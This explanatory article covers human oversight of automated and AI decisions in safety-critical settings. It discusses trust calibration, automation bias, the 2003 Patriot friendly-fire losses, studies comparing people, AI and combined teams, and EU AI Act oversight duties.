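# Human oversight of automated decisions in safety-critical systems: training operators and calibrating their trust

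## What do "human in the loop" and "calibrated trust" mean?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to watch, check or approve what a machine recommends or does. It is common wherever a mistake can kill people or destroy expensive equipment, as in aircraft cockpits, hospitals, chemical plants and satellite control rooms. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades, first with autopilots and alarms and later with artificial intelligence, and most of their vocabulary dates from the earlier period.

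For example, a program might report to a satellite controller at two in the morning that a dead rocket stage will pass very close to her satellite at about six, and advise her to fire the thrusters to raise the orbit slightly. She has an hour to accept or refuse, because after that she can no longer send the command by radio. An unnecessary maneuver would burn fuel that she cannot replace and interrupt the satellite's observations, but she may lose the satellite if she refuses a necessary one.

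The scene is invented, but the European Space Agency (ESA) is developing the software in it. The system already issues alerts and generates avoidance manoeuvres for ground teams to carry out, according to ESA's *CREAM* (2025). Operators call a predicted close approach between two objects a conjunction, and they judge it largely by its collision probability, the estimated chance that the objects will hit each other. ESA's *Software technologies supporting CREAM* reports hundreds of conjunction alerts a week for a typical satellite in low orbit, of which about two need an analyst's detailed attention after filtering.

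A decision aid is a program that raises an alert, offers a diagnosis or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

The controller is *in the loop* if the thrusters stay off until she approves the manoeuvre. She is *on the loop* if the satellite moves by itself at the scheduled time while she monitors it and can stop it. She is *out of the loop* if the satellite moves without her and she reads about it afterwards. DiNapoli (2026) gives the terms much the same meanings in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, and cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that used "in the loop" for robots that could select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".

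The practical difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. When a satellite controller falls asleep, the satellite stays where it is if the controller is in the loop, but moves if the controller is on the loop. Which default is safer depends on whether a missed manoeuvre or a mistaken one would do more damage.

One person can also occupy both positions during a single event. In *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues (2025) describe the standard practice on the ground, which is to compute a manoeuvre, upload it a few orbits ahead with a time of execution, and send a second command later if the manoeuvre turns out to be unnecessary. Someone who must approve the upload is in the loop when they do so, and then on the loop until the thrusters fire, because they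 can still cancel the manoeuvre.

The phrase "human in the loop" means little until someone says which decision it refers to. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a target on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, picks up the target with its own radar and calculates the intercept. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

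Even a person in the right place may not decide anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" only if that involvement improves the quality of the decisions. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as effectively automated, even if a person signs it.

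This is hard to detect from outside. The same document cites an external audit of VioGén, the software Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping them, but careful officers would also agree with the software about that often if it were right 95% of the time.

### Which part of the job the machine does

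A machine can take over part of a task and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree.

| Stage | The controller's task |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting radar and telescope observations of the satellite and the rocket stage |
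| Analysing it | Predicting both orbits and estimating the collision probability |
| Choosing an action | Deciding whether to move, when, and in which direction |
| Carrying it out | Sending the command and firing the thrusters |

In the night-shift scene, the software does nearly all of the first two stages and proposes an answer at the third. The controller gives her approval between the third and fourth, which is where people usually picture the human in the loop. If the software has by then used an old observation of the rocket stage, the error passes into the orbit prediction and then into the probability, and the advice on her screen still looks reasonable. She also sees only the alerts that the filter let through, out of hundreds that week.

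Designers can move the division of labour a long way in either direction. In one arrangement that Oliveira and colleagues describe, the ground detects the conjunction and designs the manoeuvre, and the satellite then uses its own latest position to decide whether the manoeuvre is still necessary. In their most autonomous arrangement the satellite assesses the risk and designs the manoeuvre itself, working from a small catalogue of nearby objects that the ground refreshes regularly. ("The ground" includes computers as well as people, so shifting a step on board does not always take it away from a human.)

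Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A controller who once calculated orbits now needs a different skill to judge orbits calculated by an automated system, quickly and mostly when something unusual has happened.

### Relying too much and too little

Reliance is how an operator acts on the machine's output, whether by accepting, checking or overriding it. Overreliance is accepting recommendations that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting recommendations that are right. Two older terms are slightly broader. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance on automation, including the lapses in monitoring that come with it, and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing automation.

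*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. In the example of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

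Disuse often has a sensible origin. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the common cause is false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real danger is. Suppose that one close pass in 10,000 is truly dangerous, and that an alarm catches every dangerous pass but also goes off for 1% of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 passes it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm will be right 99% of the time it sounds, but will also ignore the one true warning. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, cite a similar case from a study of anaesthesia, in which staff believed many of the alarms were false and ignored them.

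Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, *abuse*, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine could not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habits may start with a designer's or manager's decision.

Four more terms describe overreliance in finer detail, and writers often blur them.

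- *Complacency* is monitoring or checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants. After a quiet year, the controller stops opening the tracking data behind each alert, although one alert in ten still rests on bad data.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. She reads "manoeuvre recommended" and does not look up when anyone last observed the rocket stage.
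- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The filter discards a dangerous conjunction, no alert appears, and she does nothing.
- A *commission error* is following a recommendation that is wrong. The program advises a manoeuvre that takes the satellite closer to the debris, and she sends it.

Complacency and automation bias are tendencies in the operator, while omission and commission errors are the mistakes that can result. An operator is complacent only if she checks a machine less often than its reliability warrants, so a controller who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails is making good use of her time.

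### Trust as an attitude

People tend to rely on machines they trust, but Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. They place it in a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude (trust), the attitude to an intention, and the intention to a behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow.

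Operators' reliance on an automatic system often doesn't match their trust in it. An operator may trust the system and want to use it, but have no time to engage it. Our controller might distrust the program and accept its advice anyway, because she has four minutes left and two other alarms sounding. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change reliance without changing trust. Researchers therefore measure reliance separately, and a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an operator trusts the system.

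Lee and See sort the information that trust rests on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record, such as whether the program called the last forty conjunctions correctly. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. A controller may know, for instance, that they designed it for debris and gave little thought to satellites that steer. A new operator has no record to go on and often starts from purpose. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust because of it. Trust based on a single kind of information can be volatile, and combining several kinds makes it steadier.

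Lee and See argue that people decide how much to trust a machine partly by reasoning and partly by placing it in a familiar category, but that trust is ultimately an emotional response, and that emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse. If they are right, giving an operator a reliability figure will not be enough to make her trust match it.

General wariness of machines also offers little protection. Lee and See review a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised people, though it comes from one condition of one experiment. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. The result is at least some evidence against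 simply advising people to trust machines less.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A better aim is trust that fits the machine, and Lee and See describe the fit by three properties.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is called overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and leads to disuse.

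*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large changes in what the machine can do produce only small changes in trust.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. If the program predicts orbits well but chooses manoeuvres poorly, a controller whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the predictions and doubts the choices. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes with the program's ability from one moment or situation to the next, whereas trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes.

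The last two matter because trust can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the program makes 100 recommendations in a year. Of the 75 it makes in quiet conditions, 72 are right. The other 25 come during solar storms, when the upper atmosphere swells, the drag on satellites changes and orbit predictions get worse. Only 13 of those are right. The program is right 85% of the time overall, and the controller trusts it to exactly that degree every day. She therefore trusts it slightly too little in quiet conditions, when it is right 96% of the time, and far too much during storms, when it is right 52% of the time.

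Suppose she has time to check 25 of the 100 recommendations, and that a check always exposes an error. Since she sees no reason to doubt one day's advice more than another's, she spreads her checks evenly and can expect to catch about 4 of the 15 errors. A colleague who distrusts the program during storms spends all 25 checks there and catches 12. Both accept the other 75 recommendations unchecked. The colleague's trust is calibrated in the full sense of the term because it rises and falls with what the system can do in the current conditions.

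How does someone end up with the average? Lebiere and colleagues offer a mechanism, in the form of a computer model of memory. The model stores each encounter with the machine as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome. The strength of a stored memory is

A = log(Σ t^(−d)) + noise,

where the sum runs over every occasion on which the person met or recalled that case, t is the time since each occasion, and d sets how fast memories fade. With d at 0.5, a common value in models of this type, an occasion one day ago adds 1 to the sum and an occasion 100 days ago adds 0.1. Faced with a new case, the model gives extra weight to memories whose cues resemble the present ones, and then blends the remembered outcomes into an expectation. The researchers compared it with people who were searching aerial images for a target and could take a hint either from an automated assistant, which was instant but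 only 70% reliable, or from a human commander who was always right and five seconds slower. The model's general expectation of the assistant came out close to the participants' own ratings of its reliability.

On this account, a controller can learn to distrust the program in storms only if her screen shows that there is a storm. Without that cue, she can't tell the storm cases from the quiet ones, which are more numerous and usually more recent, so her trust moves closer to 85% as she gains experience.

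## Why keep a person in the decision, and when does it improve the outcome?

Keeping the satellite controller in the decision means paying and training her, giving her time to think, and accepting that she will sometimes refuse good advice. There are four common reasons to keep her involved anyway, and each requires something different of her.

### Four reasons for a human check

The machine may meet conditions in which nobody tested it. Engineers measure a program's error rate over a range of cases and don't know the rate outside it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls such software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, so people have to deal with them. But people don't automatically handle new situations well either. If the controller and the program both learned from quiet years, a severe solar storm will be new to both. The controller has to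 notice that conditions have changed, and she needs skills that still work in them. Automation can erode those skills, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983.

A person may also have information that the program lacks. For example, the owner of the other satellite may have just called to say he will move it. This is the hardest of the four arguments to dispute, because the controller does not need to be better than the program at predicting orbits. She only needs a separate source of information and enough time to consult it. She can add little if she sees only the program's summary of its own data.

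Then there is responsibility. When two satellites collide, their owners and governments want someone to explain the decision, and nobody can discipline a program. This argument would stand even if the controller never improved a single decision, but it does require that she could have decided otherwise. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

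- causal power, so that she can change what happens;
- epistemic access, so that she knows enough about the situation and her options;
- self-control, so that she can keep her attention on the job, choose freely and act on her choice;
- fitting intentions, so that she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make the overseer morally responsible. An organisation that appoints someone who lacks them gains a person to blame but does not reduce the risk.

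Finally, a person can stop a repeated error. Unlike a tired controller, whose mistakes are scattered, a faulty program makes the same mistake in every similar case, and across a whole fleet if every satellite runs it. An operator who sees the first bad outcome can prevent the rest. She doesn't have to judge each recommendation in the minutes available for it, so this argument depends less on her speed than the others do. But she needs to learn of outcomes promptly, have the authority to switch the program off, and have a workable way to carry on without it.

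(There are other reasons, which matter more in courts and welfare offices than in control rooms. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include justifying decisions and protecting people's dignity among the roles a human might play.)

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what happens when an overseer has little beyond the authority to refuse. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires at those it considers threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot and is therefore "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

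US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes what the Patriot crew could see. A symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no answer. They then fired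 in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Both pieces of evidence were misleading, for reasons the crew couldn't see. The criteria in Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent also met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. The RAF board thought that a crew with that view would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

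The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than 10 seconds, according to Hawley's 2007 study. The two figures may cover different stretches of time, but either would have left little time to investigate. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it covered generic threats rather than false alarms. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operator training. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing that the press obtained in 2003, described in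 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the skills crews needed to keep track of other aircraft had decayed because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

None of the inquiries treated the decision to shoot down the Tornado as misconduct. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew that fired had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and found no negligence.

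After the first loss, the Army added a human check, and the second loss happened with that check in place. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until commanders had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself. He thought firing still needed his approval (in the loop), but his order had left him able only to stop it (on the loop). The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, searched with its own seeker, and found the F/A-18.

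The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that only nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. About 60 batteries were watching, and together they observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the software had misclassified only one in a million of these observations, it would have endangered several aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

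Patriot's automation was also good at the job it was built for. The crews engaged all nine missiles, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Hawley accepts that an attack by many missiles at once would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, but he objects to calling the arrangement human control when the operators can't exercise it. After 35 years with Patriot, he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar incidents still occurred in tests.

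Accident inquiries study only the wrong shots that crews let through, so they don't show how many others crews prevented. To find out whether a person helps on balance, researchers have to compare people, machines and the two combined on the same cases.

### People, machines and the two combined

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest such comparison. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

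The combinations of people and automated systems did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 on tasks where participants chose among fixed options, as an overseer usually does. Tasks where they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

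Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that changed the task but kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

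These averages cover very different experiments, some with doctors and others with online workers, and many gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, found that most of them overlooked design features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Experiments that gave feedback tended to show better results from combining people and AI. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between experiments rather than within them, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, a controller who never learns how her decisions turned out is in a poor position to improve.

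*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and the trial drew attention because this gap was so large.

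The trial can't show that the doctors overruled a better diagnostician. They had a chat window but no training in using it, and they weren't required to get the model's full diagnosis. When the model worked alone, the researchers gave it the whole case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The trial does show that giving a capable professional a capable system isn't enough to match what the better of the two would achieve alone.

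*From tool to teammate*, a 2026 follow-up by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, suggests that much of the loss Goh and colleagues found came from how the doctors and the model worked together. It tested 70 clinicians with the same cases and scoring scheme, again with GPT-4, but changed the procedure. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85% and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional references. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The new procedure therefore recovered most of the loss, but the doctors still added nothing measurable to the model's score. In 8% of the cases where doctors answered first, their score on the final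 diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the model.

Newer systems have a larger lead over doctors working alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors review the results. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, although the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects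 it will probably make the results worse.

They may be right about some tasks. But most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, where the written file contains everything anyone knows about the patient. This removes the advantage of a doctor who can examine the patient in person. Two of the four authors also have business interests in medical AI. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research up to October 2025, reported benefits from combining people and AI, particularly in reading scans and other diagnostic material. The two reviews need not contradict each other, since a team can do better than the doctor alone but worse than the machine alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether anyone would let the machine work alone.

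### Green's case against oversight rules

So far the worry has been that a person adds too little. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring one can do positive harm. He examined 41 policy documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. (The duties that such rules impose are a matter for the next section.)

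Green first claims that most of the evidence shows people failing to oversee algorithms well. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk-assessment software, but often to detain people it recommended releasing, and more harshly when the defendant is Black. He considers it almost paradoxical that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

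His second claim, which follows from the first, is that an ineffective check still reassures people, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. It also gives agencies and vendors someone to blame when a tool fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

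Similarly, after the F/A-18 was lost in the Patriot case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. It judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in these arrangements are often beyond the human's control, and warns against making that person a legal scapegoat.

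Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because there are well-documented cases of operators catching a machine's errors. In one case that Green himself mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. If oversight sometimes works, it makes sense to find out why. Crootof, Kaminski and Price similarly argue that regulators should regulate the human-in-the-loop system as a whole instead of carelessly placing a person inside it.

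Green's examples come from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where the right answer is often disputed and may take years to become clear. They may be less relevant to pilots and plant operators, who train for longer and usually learn sooner whether they were right. However, Patriot crews were also trained operators of a safety-critical system, and their training made things worse.

Green and his critics both want effective oversight of algorithms. Green wants agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. He and his critics differ mainly over what to assume when nobody has checked whether the oversight works. Green's position is stronger here, because the results above give no reason to presume that a human check helps.

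### When a human check should lower the error rate

Some simple arithmetic shows what a check has to achieve. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *s* the chance that she spoils a right one. After her review the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s,

which is lower than *e* only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s.

Suppose the controller corrects half of the program's errors. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, she reduces the total number of errors as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 18 of its correct recommendations. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is one in 198. A software update that makes the program more accurate can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she performs as well as before.

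The same arithmetic explains Cabrera's results. In both tasks, the AI was wrong about 27 of every 100 items. In the bird task, people and the AI together scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors. In the hotel review task, they introduced four more errors per 100 items than they corrected.

Some errors also do more harm than others, so each side of the inequality needs to be weighted by the harm at stake. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong. A second look that stopped both would have saved three lives, but a crew that hesitated over the other nine might have let a ballistic missile through to the troops below. After the second loss, the Air Force took over the authority to fire. Hawley says this arrangement was often too slow for use against ballistic missiles, though no more of them came.

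A check should therefore help most where the reviewer's mistakes fall on different cases from the machine's. Separate information is the surest way to bring that about, and designers can lose it by accident. Everett and colleagues found that when doctors gave their answers first, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, against 3% when the model went first. The model had apparently anchored on what the doctors wrote. Asking the person to commit herself before she sees the advice is a common recommendation, and Green counts it among the more promising ones, but it protects only her side of the comparison. The other opinion is independent only if the software doesn't see hers. (Nor is it clear that going first helps the doctor. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the model's analysis first did better by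 about nine points.)

Sending people fewer, well-chosen cases also helps. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine proceeds alone. If it has several, a person picks among them. On certain tasks this was more accurate than giving the person a free choice. The person also has more time for each case and doesn't have to stay alert through thousands of easy ones. The Patriot commander who requested Hawley's investigation described that kind of monitoring as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The method's main weakness is that the person never sees the cases that the machine gets wrong with confidence.

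Whoever runs the system has to measure *c* and *s* to know whether the inequality holds. They can't calculate either from an acceptance rate, such as the 95% in the audit of the Spanish police software. To measure them, someone has to record what the machine advised, what the person decided and what turned out to be right, including when the person and the machine agreed.

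## What do laws and standards require of the people who oversee machines?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, the broadest law on the subject, places duties on *providers*, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and *deployers*, which use the system in their work. The main oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category made up of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as running an electricity supply. The Act does not require anyone to measure how many errors a human reviewer corrects or introduces.

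### Article 14: the design of the system

Article 14 binds the provider. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
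- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. This list covers two of them, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. It covers self-control less well, because it sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many alerts one person handles. A satellite controller with four minutes to handle three alarms could have every ability on the list and still approve whatever appears on her screen.

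The EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on machines, though statutes rarely name a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable the people who oversee AI systems to be aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this duty goes far enough. People also over-rely on machines because of their working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and they want technical standards to reflect current research on how people work with AI.

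The most specific rule in Article 14 covers systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities, and police made the wrongful arrest in Green's Detroit example.

### Article 26: the overseer's employer

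Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The article doesn't specify hours of training, an examination or a refresher course. Companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that they comply, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether they are competent.

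The deployer's other duties are more concrete. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation needs those logs to find out whether its reviewers help, but it also needs records of what the overseer decided and what turned out to be right, which Article 26 doesn't require.

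The Patriot crews of 2003 show why the meaning of "necessary" matters, although the Act would not have applied to them because they used a military system. They had completed the Army's training, but it had not covered the system's known errors. An inspector would have found nothing wrong in their training records, but might have discovered the problem by asking them how the system fails.

### Article 4: AI literacy

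Article 4 covers AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, what they can do and how they go wrong. It applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The original wording, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, to the best of their ability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new wording, providers and deployers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

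Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty still extends to contractors and to organisations of any size. The change is also smaller than it looks, since even under the old wording employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, according to the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*. The law does not settle whether such teaching protects people from a machine's errors.

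### When the high-risk rules start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law.

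Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules unless the design changes significantly. A private water company could buy a control system in 2030 that first went on sale in early 2027, and neither the company nor the manufacturer would have to comply with Article 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

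### Satellites and other infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the amendments marked. For infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. At a waterworks, a program that warns of dangerous pressure is a safety component, but one that schedules pumps for when electricity is cheap is not, unless a bad schedule could burst a main.

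Spaceflight is not on the list, and the Act's list of product laws includes none on spacecraft. The collision-avoidance program in the night-shift scene is therefore probably not high-risk, although its failure could destroy a satellite. A similar program for a communications satellite might be high-risk, because critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks, and keeping the satellite intact arguably protects the network. For most civil satellite operators in the EU, the Act's only staff requirement is the literacy duty in Article 4. Even that applies only if the software counts as AI, and a program that just applies formulas written by engineers may not. Satellite operators get most of their guidance from sources other than the Act.

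The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers those sold for both military and civil use.

### Aviation

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to AI in aircraft and other products that EU aviation law covers. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this instruction to more parts of aviation law and gave machinery, including much factory equipment, similar treatment. In both sectors, these requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in a different section of the Act. Unless the sector rules add an equivalent of Article 26, the law will require that systems be designed so that people can oversee them, but not that a competent person actually oversee them.

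In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on those rules. EASA holds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it sorts AI systems into levels by their relationship to the person using them. Level 1 systems assist a person, as a decision aid does. Level 2 systems work with the person as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be far away or, according to EASA's announcement of its latest concept paper, "not present during the operation".

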